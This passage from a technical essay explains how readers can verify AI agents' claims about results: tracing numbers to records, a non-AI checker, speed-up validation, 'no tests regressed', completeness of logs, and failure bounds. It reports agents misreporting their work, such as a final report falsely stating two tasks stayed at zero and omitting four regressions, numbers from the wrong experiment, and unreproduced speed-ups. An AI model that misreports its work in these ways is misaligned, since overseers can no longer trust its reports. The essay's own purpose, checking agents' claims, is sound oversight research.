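Without the log, $l$ is 0 and the expression becomes $r \cdot d$, so there is still an answer. Setting $d$ to 0 makes the whole expression 0, so there is no answer without the diff.

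That works for answers that are either present or absent. Deleting a row from a sum usually leaves an answer, but a different one. A system could list the answer for every possible subset of rows, which means eight answers for three rows and over a million for twenty. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoid this by attaching the labels to the values inside the sum. Take the new times of the first three pairs, 8, 9 and 19 hours, and label their rows $a$, $b$ and $c$:

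$$\text{sum} = a \otimes 8 + b \otimes 9 + c \otimes 19$$

The symbol $\otimes$ ties a value to the label of its row. The sum is 36 hours if every label is 1, 17 if the reader sets $c$ to 0 to leave out the third row, and 55 if $c$ is 2 because that row was entered twice by mistake. A count is a sum of ones, $a \otimes 1 + b \otimes 1 + c \otimes 1$, and an average is the sum divided by the count. The average is 12 hours with all three rows, 8.5 without the third, and 13.75 with the third counted twice.

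Why-provenance can't distinguish these calculations. The witness for the sum of 36 is all three rows, and so is the witness for the average of 12. A pointer that names the right rows but omits the function therefore leaves the reader guessing, as "see the results file" does for the 8 percent claim. The labelled expression also lets the reader test how much the answer depends on any one row without going back to the data. (Medians fit the scheme less well, because a median can't be built up by adding one row's contribution at a time. For those, a reader needs the rows themselves and a procedure to rerun.)

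The provenance expression has no label for runs that were never entered in the table, so provenance can establish which metric, baseline and estimator were used, but only part of how the runs were selected.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents seldom supply anything like such an expression. They write a number in a sentence, and the reader has to work out which record it came from. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how often tracing a number to its record fails. It uses the public data from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The data include 135 submissions, each with its full working directory.

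The benchmark's judge, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times, and only 21 submissions passed its integrity check. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. The paper did not match the code in 52 percent of the cases where that criterion applied, and numbers did not trace to recorded outputs in 38 percent. Hard-coded results turned up in 1 percent. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine.

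A failed criterion doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or took it from the wrong place. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand:

| Label | Meaning | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
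| Not found | No result file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's own files. When the sample is weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, the share is 81 percent. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since some were quoted from earlier literature and others looked like quantities the agent had worked out while writing and never saved.

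Many of the wrong-source errors involve one of the four parts of an aggregate claim. In one case, the paper reported a mean over three seeds, but the matching value came from a single seed, so the estimator was wrong. In another, the paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different experiment. In a third, the paper credited the new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that came from the baseline run. A few matches were coincidences, such as an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 whose only counterpart in the files was a timing line of 1.57 seconds.

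Two members of the research team assigned the labels. They agreed on 94 percent of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 5 changed, all to "wrong source", so the published count for that label may be slightly low. All the numbers come from one benchmark, so the split might differ in other kinds of work.

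### How the checker decides

Searching the files for the reported number fails as an automatic test here, because misattributed numbers are in the files by definition, and a large results folder contains so many values that almost any number matches one. In the labelled samples, the search found matches for 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also altered the last digits of real numbers, and 88 percent of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

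Their own checker, an ordinary program with no language model in it, tests whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes.

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent and at least two significant digits. It keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It indexes the values in machine-written result files, each with its context, such as the names of the fields that lead to it. It skips code, notes and the paper itself, because an agent's own prose is no evidence that an experiment produced a number.
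3. It looks for values that round to the reported number at the reported precision. For a percentage it also tries multiplying by 100, so a stored 0.0804 matches 8.04 percent. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as very long lists.
4. It scores how well the context of each match fits the context of the claim. If $C$ is the set of words around the claim and $E$ the set of words around the stored value, the score is

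$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are the same claim with the last digits shifted slightly. For 0.4583 the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. It certifies the claim if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The best match, a field called `half_chain_entropy_bits` with the value 0.87487, scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker left the claim uncertified. The annotators had labelled the first claim traceable and the second wrong-source.

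Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score. Adding it to plain matching raised precision, the share of certified claims that were traceable, from 77 to 92 percent. The decoys did not raise precision on the labelled claims, but they cut the share of altered numbers accepted from 18.9 to 1.3 percent. They therefore protect against invented numbers, which were rare in this sample.

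An invented example shows where errors can still get through. Suppose the words around a claimed value are "new optimizer validation loss", and the value's only match is labelled "old optimizer loss seed3". They share two words out of six, so the score is $2/(\sqrt{6}\sqrt{4}) = 0.41$, far above the threshold, although the value belongs to the old optimizer. The decoys would prevent this error only if a neighbouring value had an equally good label. Real contexts contain more words, so real scores tend to be lower. A single seed's value presented as a mean would be just as hard to catch, because nearly all the words are the same.

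### What a missing certificate means

Across both labelled samples, 78 of the 85 claims the checker certified were traceable, which is 92 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 84 to 97. The thresholds were fixed before anyone labelled a claim, so the labels can't have influenced them. But coverage is low, as the checker certifies only about 23 percent of the claims in a paper and finds about a third of the traceable ones.

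Of the 126 labelled claims it didn't certify, 80 were still traceable, so reading "not certified" as "unsupported" would be wrong for most of them. Some of the 80 were in sentences with so many numbers that the context score fell just below the threshold. Others came from dense grids of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the checker. Given the labelling guide and the three best matches for each claim, it recognized 95 percent of the traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 47 wrong-source claims. The checker accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported claims. Of the 129 claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. It seems sensible to use the checker first and have the model sort the remaining claims for human review, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest.

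They also ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified 76 percent of the numbers from one OpenAI agent, astra-6, and 63 percent from another, sol-5.6, but 8 to 17 percent from each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because among labelled traceable claims the checker certified 50 percent for sol-5.6 and 49 percent for the other agents together. This argument is weak because the sampling plan took about 40 percent of each submission's labelled claims from the certified ones, whatever their true share, which alone makes the two figures more similar. Also, a checker that found only a third of an agent's traceable numbers could not certify 76 percent of all its numbers at this precision. It must find a larger share of the traceable numbers for the OpenAI agents, perhaps because their result files have clearer field names.

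The official judge's verdicts also need some caution. The judge is an OpenAI model and gave OpenAI's agents the best marks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and criteria. This judge also ranked the OpenAI agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. But it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6, and the two agreed on 22. The second judge was most lenient toward agents from its own company, though the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain part of the gap. The ranking of the companies therefore seems more reliable than any pass rate.

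All of this concerns numbers that should be somewhere in the files. "8 percent faster across runs" isn't in any of the invented agent's files, and the checker would skip it because the number has only one significant digit. The checker would search for "8.0%", but could at best find an unrelated 8.0. To check a number that the agent computed while writing, the reader has to redo the computation.

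### What agents offer in support of a speed-up

Open-source projects receive many such claims, because agents open pull requests to make software faster. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) classified the evidence given in a few hundred of these pull requests. Some kind of evidence was included in 45.7 percent of the agents' pull requests and 63.6 percent of the human ones. Of those with evidence, 25 percent of the agents' and 49 percent of the humans' used a benchmark (a timed test of the code). Agents mostly argued from the code, for instance that a new algorithm needs fewer steps. One claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up without including any benchmark code.

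By mid-2026 much of that gap had closed. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 pull requests from agents with 1,130 from humans, matched by week:

| | Agents | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, mainly a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those, mainly reasoning from the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
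| Of those, gave any performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because an argument without any measurement counts as validation. Benchmarks were the main evidence in under 40 percent of all the agents' pull requests. The share was only somewhat higher for humans, so leaving out figures is a common habit among developers that agents have picked up. Language models assigned the categories in this larger study, and Peng and colleagues accepted the reported evidence without running any of the code.

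### What happened when researchers ran the code

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the code to check claimed speed-ups. They first drew 30 fixes from a set of 1,262 performance fixes by six coding agents. Projects had rejected all 30, and each fix's description reported a measurement. Seven couldn't be run. For the other 23, an AI agent timed the old and new code three times each on the same task. A claim counted as reproduced if the measured gain was at least half the claimed one, so a claimed doubling of speed needed a measured speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Six claims were reproduced, four were partly reproduced, and 13 weren't reproduced at all. The median measured speed-up was 1.02 times.

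They also tested 30 fixes that projects had accepted, using a stricter protocol with 12 runs of each version at three task sizes. A fix met their standard if the new version was at least 5 percent faster at the largest size, by a statistically clear margin, and reached the claimed figure if there was one. Eighteen fixes met this standard, three were faster but fell short of the claimed figure, and nine showed no clear gain or were slower. Only ten of the 30 came with a claimed figure, and four of those reached it.

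The results don't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad. Qi and colleagues rule out comparing the two groups because the groups differ in how they were sampled, how they were measured and what counted as success. Neither result is a rate for agents' fixes in general. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, the testing agent had to construct the task itself, and it may have chosen one on which the fix would not help. The accepted fixes had to be easy to build and run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains easily vanish.

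The individual failures are more informative than the totals. One agent claimed to have sped up an add-on for the 3D program Blender, but its before and after measurements both came from the same branch of the code, so there was no baseline. The change made one benchmark 57 times slower. In another project, GitHub Copilot postponed some slow loading until the program's first command, and the description reported that loading time fell from about 170 to 13 milliseconds. The maintainer replied that every session runs a first command, so every session would still do the loading. The figure may well have been right, but it didn't measure how long users wait.

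The choice of task can even determine whether a change makes the code faster or slower. A fix to a Java library replaced an item-by-item search of a list with one that repeatedly halves the list. The new code was 9 percent slower with the four items in the agent's own test and 4.8 times faster with 600 items, so neither number alone describes the fix's effect. Eight of the 30 accepted fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that delivered were faster only at the larger sizes. A claim like "4.8 times faster" should therefore include the size of the task, just as the other claim should include "over the five pairs that finished without a restart".

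Small effects also need careful timing. Qi and colleagues cite cloud experiments by Laaber and colleagues (2019) in which a 10 percent slowdown was detectable only when both versions ran on the same machine in random order. An 8 percent gain is even smaller. If the invented agent ran all its old jobs first and its new jobs the next day on another machine, the saving could come entirely from the change of machine. A reader could not tell this from a results file that lists only seeds, code versions and minutes.

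The tests that came with the accepted fixes were little help in checking this. In 17 of the 28 fixes where the comparison was possible, the agent's tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't detect the improvement. In 14 of the 30 accepted fixes, the new code behaved differently from the old in ways that the description didn't mention, on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

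## Negative claims over a complete list, such as "no tests regressed"

"No tests regressed" is a claim about every test on a list. Let $L$ be the list of tests that ran before the change, and let $B(t)$ and $A(t)$ be the outcomes of test $t$ before and after it. The claim is then

$$\text{for every } t \in L:\quad \text{not}\,\big(B(t) = \text{pass} \;\text{ and }\; A(t) = \text{fail}\big)$$

A single test that passed before the change and failed after it would refute this claim, but supporting the claim takes evidence about every test in $L$. A pass after the change or a failure before it is enough to show that a test did not regress. For a suite of 2,400 tests, a reader therefore needs 2,400 such results from the two test reports, one for each test.

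Spot checks don't help much here, because a random sample that can give a good estimate of an average can easily miss a few exceptions. Suppose 2,380 tests used to pass and three of them now fail. A reader who checks 100 of the 2,380 at random has about a 12 percent chance of finding at least one of the three, and would have to check about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, give an example of a single record refuting a claim of this form. They had coding agents build, extend or improve other AI agents. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had five rounds to raise an agent's score on PinchBench, a benchmark of many separate tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final report stated that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but its development record shows scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

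The same report also left something out. The agent had noted that its second version, the one it went on to deliver, raised the average score on the practice tasks from 72.8 to 76.5, and that four tasks got worse:

| Task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting summary | 97 | 0 |
| Spreadsheet | 99 | 5 |
| Contract | 100 | 62 |
| System log | 36 | 22 |

The final report mentions none of the four regressions. It also doesn't claim that "no task regressed", which any row of this table would have refuted, so someone checking the report sentence by sentence would have had nothing to compare with the table.

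Wang and colleagues also compared other final reports with the agents' records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building an agent from scratch and 3 of 19 on improving one. All nine of these reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The audit counted only contradictions, so it would not have flagged a report that merely left out regressions.

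### Twenty failures before and twenty after

An average can rise while four tasks collapse, and a count of failures can hide regressions in the same way. Suppose an agent changes a large repository and the two test reports have these totals:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 2,400 | 2,392 |
| Passed | 2,380 | 2,351 |
| Failed | 20 | 20 |
| Skipped | 0 | 21 |

The agent sees 20 failures both times and writes, "No tests regressed." Matching the reports by test name gives a different picture:

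| | Passes after | Fails after | Skipped after | Missing after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed before | 2,348 | 3 | 21 | 8 | 2,380 |
| Failed before | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| *Total* | *2,351* | *20* | *21* | *8* | *2,400* |

Three tests that used to pass now fail, so the claim is false. The failure count stayed at 20 only because the change also repaired three other tests. A reader could not have worked this out from the totals alone, which are compatible with any number of regressions from 0 to 20. The same 20 tests could have failed both times, or all 20 old failures could now pass while 20 other tests have started to fail.

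Now suppose the agent fixes the three regressions and writes the sentence again. Whether it is now true depends on the 29 tests that passed before and have no result now. According to the formula, a test that didn't run has not failed, so it hasn't regressed either. On that reading, an agent could make the claim true by deleting the whole test suite. A reader who sees "no tests regressed" probably takes it to mean something stronger:

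$$\text{for every } t \in L \text{ with } B(t) = \text{pass}:\quad A(t) = \text{pass}$$

The two claims are equivalent when every test runs both times and either passes or fails. In this case they differ by 29 tests. Before the fix, between 3 and 32 tests would have gone from pass to fail if every test had run.

There may be good reasons for the gap. The 21 skipped tests might need a graphics processor that the machine lacked, and the agent might have deleted the other eight along with a feature that the user no longer wanted. Renaming is another common reason for a test to appear missing, but it can't explain these eight. A renamed test would add a new name to the later report, and all 2,392 names in that report also occur in the earlier one.

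A pointer for "no tests regressed" therefore has to lead to three things:

1. the two complete lists of tests, each with every outcome and the version of the code that produced it;
2. a comparison that matches the lists test by test, in a form that the reader can rerun;
3. an explanation for every test in the earlier list that neither passed nor failed in the later run.

An agent that had all this would probably not write "no tests regressed" in the first place. It could write, "Of the 2,380 tests that passed before, 2,348 still pass and 3 now fail; 21 need a graphics processor and did not run, and I deleted 8 with the old export feature." (Even this assumes that no test is flaky, meaning that it can pass and fail on the same code.)

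### When a missing entry means "no"

The comparison is only as reliable as the two lists. Many test programs print only the names of the tests that failed, so the reader has to infer that the others passed. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes the assumption behind this inference. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any basic fact that doesn't follow from the database counts as false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, we can conclude that there is no such flight. Under the *open-world assumption*, the missing entry doesn't tell us whether the flight exists.

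Reiter's example has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C), and a table of who teaches whom:

| Teacher | Student |
| --- | --- |
| a | A |
| a | B |
| b | B |
| c | C |

Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the question has no answer, because the table contains no negative facts. To get c and d under that assumption, someone would have to add the eight pairs that do not hold, and in most databases such pairs far outnumber the ones that do. Leaving them out saves a great deal of space but, as Reiter points out, presumes total knowledge of the subject. In the invented suite, a reader who applied the closed-world assumption to a list of the 20 failures would count the 29 tests without a result as passes.

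The closed-world assumption can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a log ends with "1 failed" but has lost the part that names the test. The log doesn't prove that any particular test failed, so the assumption implies that none did, which contradicts the total. Reiter showed that this can happen when a database records that one of several things is true but not which one.

The closed-world assumption is one of three that Reiter later used to describe ordinary databases in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*. The second, *domain closure*, is that no individuals exist beyond those in the database. For a test report, this means that no test is missing from the list altogether. The third is that different names refer to different individuals, and a renamed test violates this assumption.

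In practice a record is often complete for some things and not for others. Simon Razniewski, Werner Nutt and other database researchers have studied *completeness statements*, which assert that a record contains every item within a stated scope. Let $D$ be the record, $D^*$ everything that it would contain if nothing were missing, and $G$ the condition that defines the scope. The statement is then

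$$\{x \in D^* : G(x)\} \subseteq D$$

If $D$ includes every item that satisfies $G$, any such item missing from $D$ does not exist. Whether other missing items exist remains unknown. So if a test report states "this includes every test in the folder `tests/unit`", a reader can conclude that a unit test missing from the report does not exist, but can't conclude the same about other tests.

A comparison of two records is complete only where both records are complete. If the earlier report covers the whole suite and the later one covers only the unit tests, the agent can claim at most that no unit tests regressed. *Identifying the Extent of Completeness of Query Answers over Partially Complete Databases* (Razniewski, Korn and colleagues, 2015) gives a general method for deriving the complete part of a query's answer from the complete parts of the tables it uses.

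A completeness statement is itself a claim, and if an agent simply writes "these are all the tests", it has given no evidence for it. Most test programs can list the tests they find in the code without running any of them, and a reader can compare that list with the names in the report. (Code that no test covers is outside the scope either way.)

### Whether language models notice incomplete evidence

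Agents often have to judge for themselves whether a record is complete enough for a "no". Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested how well language models do this. Every question in their benchmark, CROWN-QA, asks about something that the supplied text doesn't contain, and the model has to answer either "no" or "unknown". If $S(q)$ is the scope of the question and $S(E)$ the scope of the evidence, "no" is correct only when

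$$E \text{ is complete for } S(E) \quad\text{and}\quad S(q) \subseteq S(E)$$

In one of their examples, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees some titles, none of which contains the phrase. If they come from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown" because the evidence is partial. It is also "unknown" if they come from the official index of the main track, which is complete but too narrow. The evidence in a test report can also be partial, for instance when an agent keeps only the last 50 lines of the output, or too narrow, when it runs only the unit tests.

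The main part of the benchmark is 2,500 pairs of invented cases on topics such as student records, grant rules and drug warnings. The two cases in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in what the text conveys about coverage. The right answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other, so a model that answers both the same way gets at least one wrong.

Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are small models, and the results may not carry over to the much larger ones that do most serious coding work. *Over-closure* is the share of "unknown" cases in which a model answered "no", and *under-closure* is the share of "no" cases in which it answered "unknown". The table gives over-closure first, then under-closure, in percent:

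| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, reason step by step | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" when unsure | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then review the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
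| State both scopes, then decide | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| State both scopes, reason step by step | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Without the rule, every model was more likely to give an unjustified "no" than an unjustified "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 23–48 percent to 68–80 percent. Other instructions mostly reduced one error but increased the other. For example, when Qwen reviewed its own answers, its over-closure fell to 8.8 percent, but it answered "unknown" in 42.3 percent of the cases where the evidence was complete.

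The totals hide a much sharper failure, which depends on how the text conveys its coverage. For pairs of complete and partial evidence, the next table gives the percentage with both answers right, using the rule and step-by-step reasoning:

| How the text conveys coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicitly ("this is the complete list") | 94.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
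| In other words ("the official registry of all…") | 97.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Implicitly, by the kind of source | 8.7 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| With a distracting mention of some complete source | 33.3 | 75.6 | 61.5 |

On implicit coverage, all three models did worse than chance, since flipping a coin for each answer would get 25 percent of pairs right. In one of these pairs, the model sees the same three titles from either "the master index" of a conference's proceedings or its "highlights digest". The models were usually right about sources like the master index (92 to 99 percent) but rarely recognized sources like the highlights digest as partial (7 to 22 percent). Qwen and Haiku did slightly worse on the implicitly partial cases with step-by-step reasoning than with the rule alone.

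Nearly all the errors were definite answers based on incomplete lists, such as a highlights digest, which plainly leaves papers out. Min and colleagues took the correct answers from the settings that generated each case, and a "master index" might well have gaps, but that would only excuse a model for answering "unknown" about the master index.

Some prompts had the models state both scopes, which gives some idea of where the errors arise. A program compared these statements with the correct scopes and recorded the earliest mistake in each wrong answer. In 45 to 72 percent of wrong answers, depending on the model, that mistake was in the description of what the evidence covered. A model that mistakes a digest for a full list can still answer wrongly even if it knows the rule.

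The pattern also appeared in real documents. For 266 questions about conference proceedings, the models saw the titles from both relevant collections, the titles from only one, or a selection of titles from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they correctly answered "unknown" in 94 to 100 percent of cases when they saw only one collection. When they saw a selection from both, Qwen did so in 66.5 percent of cases, Haiku in 27.8 percent and Gemma in 3.4 percent.

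For agents' reports, the most useful comparison is between the explicit and implicit cases. The same models got almost every pair right when the text stated its coverage, but almost every pair wrong when they had to infer it. Test output that an agent has cut to its last 50 lines is an implicit case, since those lines may not show that the rest is missing. A line such as "results for 50 of 2,392 tests" would make it explicit and is easy to add.

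### How one record can prove an absence

So far, a reader has needed the whole list to check that something isn't on it. If the list is sorted and its owner has committed to it beforehand, one short record can be enough. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, uses this method to answer requests for names that don't exist.

DNSSEC, the system's security extension, protects answers against forgery. The owner of a group of names signs the records for them with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. But the owner can't sign a separate denial for every name that someone might mistype. *Signed denial of existence*, in the form that the Internet standard RFC 4034 defined in 2005, works as follows:

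1. The owner sorts all the existing names. Suppose they are alpha, delta and kilo.
2. For each name, the owner writes a record that gives the next name in the list: alpha → delta, delta → kilo, and kilo → alpha to close the circle.
3. The owner signs the three records and passes them to the servers that answer requests. These servers don't need the private key.
4. Someone asks for the address of golf. The server finds no such name and returns the signed record delta → kilo.
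5. The software that asked checks the signature, then checks that golf falls between delta and kilo in the sort order. The record shows that nothing exists between those two names, so golf does not exist.

(The answer must also rule out a wildcard, an entry that matches any name, which can take a second record of the same kind.)

Each signed record is a completeness statement for one gap in the list, so the proof stays the same length however long the list is. The order matters because in an unsorted list golf could be anywhere, and the reader would have to check every entry. Signing in advance matters because a server that could write the list after seeing the question could leave golf out.

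The same method would work for the invented test suite. Suppose the test program sorts the names of the 20 failing tests and signs each neighbouring pair. To show that `test_login` is not among them, an agent would need to cite only the pair `test_load` → `test_merge`. For "no tests regressed", the relevant list is of regressions. If it is empty, one signed record can establish that, but only because the signer has already compared all 2,400 tests. The reader doesn't have to repeat the comparison but has to trust that the signer did it properly. Similarly, if an owner forgets to enter a working server in the DNS list, the signed denial that the server exists will be false but still pass verification.

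If the test program had published the 2,400 test names, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them, before the agent changed anything, that would have exposed part of the problem in the example. The agent could not then have presented the remaining 2,392 tests as the full suite.

### Rules for certifying a search

A log usually has no index of what did not happen, so someone has to search all of it to support a claim such as "the agent never cancelled the order". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out rules for when such a search counts as evidence in *Beyond Corrected Memory*. They study groups of AI agents that share a memory and have duties, such as cancelling an order by a deadline if someone withdraws approval for it. To find that an agent violated this duty, a checker must establish that no valid cancellation took place in time.

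In CAVERT, the checking system that Yu and colleagues built, a language model reads the log one page at a time. If it finds no cancellation on a page, that result applies to that page only. An ordinary program then accepts a certificate of absence for the whole log if

- the certificate lists every event in the supplied log;
- each page has one completed review with a negative result;
- the deadline is an event that exists in the log;
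- no review found a valid cancellation.

If the search is incomplete or a review is uncertain, the program treats the cancellation as unknown, and the verdict becomes "undetermined" instead of "violation". If a review finds a valid cancellation and the evidence it cites passes the program's checks, the duty counts as fulfilled and the verdict is "no violation". Yu and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented log of four events, in which a purchasing agent approves a supplier whose eligibility nobody has verified. The log fits on one page, the search finds no later correction, and the verdict is "violation". When they change only the number of completed pages in the certificate, from one to zero, the verdict becomes "undetermined".

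On a long log, these conditions will often block a certificate that would have been correct. Suppose the model wrongly reports a cancellation on 2 percent of pages. On a log of 40 pages, the chance that it raises no false alarm is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45 percent, so more than half of the true absences would go uncertified. A false alarm can also turn a real violation into "no violation", because the program checks that the cited events exist and that the quotations match the log, but not that the model interpreted them correctly. If the model misreads the one page that contains a cancellation and misses it, the conditions can't prevent a false verdict of "violation".

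A complete and accurate search still covers only what the system recorded. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and require separate evidence that the log captured all relevant channels up to the deadline. They also measured how much a missing kind of record can matter. Human annotators judged 450 pairs of runs using the full evidence, and in 398 pairs one run fulfilled a duty that the other violated. Yu and colleagues then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a message had arrived or whether a repair was still in effect at the deadline. In 328 of the 398 pairs (82 percent), the remaining evidence was identical for both runs, so any checker that gives the same verdict on the same input must be wrong about one of them. Restoring the evidence made 321 of the 328 pairs distinguishable again. They chose what to remove because they expected it to matter, so the 82 percent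 is not an estimate of how often real logs have such gaps.

CAVERT itself did not always detect when a log was too incomplete to show whether a violation had occurred. In another test, Yu and colleagues removed delivery confirmations and several other kinds of record from 180 logs, then reassessed the correct verdict for each log using the remaining records. The correct verdict was "undetermined" for 76 logs, but CAVERT returned "no violation" for 25 of them.

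With a test suite, a reader can compare the report with the tests in the code, but there is often no such independent list of an agent's actions. If an agent deletes a file through a tool that the logging doesn't cover, the log has no entry for the deletion. A search of every page of the log will then meet all four conditions and still lead to the false conclusion that the agent deleted nothing.

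## Negative claims where no complete list exists

A reader can check "no tests regressed" against a list of tests. If the invented agent had written "nothing broke" instead, the claim would cover everything the program does, on every input and every machine. Nobody has a list of those behaviours, and the tests cover only the ones somebody thought worth testing. "No earlier work does this", a common claim in research reports, has the same problem, because some papers are in no database and others describe the same method under a different name.

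When no complete list exists, an agent can only search and report that it found nothing. The pointer can give at most the search, its scope and its *power*, the probability that the search would find the thing if it existed. With a completeness statement, the agent could conclude from an empty search that the thing doesn't exist, but nobody can make such a statement about all behaviours or all papers.

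### Zero failures in 300 runs

The simplest search repeats one kind of trial. Say the agent runs the new code on 300 random inputs from real use, and it never fails. The true failure rate $q$ could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

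For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so $q \approx 3/n$. With 300 trials the bound is about 1 percent. This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when they have more than 30 cases. They worried that doctors would read a complication rate of zero as proof of safety.

With fewer trials, the approximation is poor and the bound is high. For the five clean training runs cited to support "training is now stable", the exact bound is 45 percent, so those runs don't rule out loss spikes in nearly half of runs.

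The bound is also a limit, not an estimate, and it can mislead in further calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that the caution built into such a bound can backfire, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If a program has twenty features, each with 300 clean trials, adding the twenty 1 percent bounds gives a 20 percent risk for a session that uses every feature once. But if the trials are independent, they amount to 300 clean sessions, and the bound for a whole session is still 1 percent.

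### Flaky tests

The same arithmetic shows how easily tests can miss an intermittent regression. If a regression makes a test fail in 20 percent of runs, a single run will miss it 80 percent of the time, and ten runs will all pass with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7 percent. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent, and 21 to bring it below 1 percent.

Flaky tests cause false alarms too. If a test fails in 20 percent of runs both before and after an edit, a single run of each version has a 16 percent chance ($0.8 \times 0.2$) of showing a pass before and a failure after, although nothing regressed. Rerunning only the new code won't show whether the failure rate changed, so the agent has to run the old code repeatedly as well and compare the rates.

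All of these figures assume independence, and that assumption often fails. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, analysed data from 24 Java projects whose test suites another team had run 10,000 times each. The data contain 810 flaky tests. For every pair of flaky tests in a project, Parry and colleagues compared the sets of runs in which each test failed, using the Jaccard distance:

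$$J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one test failed in three runs, and another failed in the same three and two more, the distance between them is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. Grouping the tests by this distance put 75 percent of them in clusters that tend to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. The main causes were network problems and unstable external dependencies. Industrial software also has shared failures. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) examines 127 issue reports from the SAP HANA database that each link to several flaky tests.

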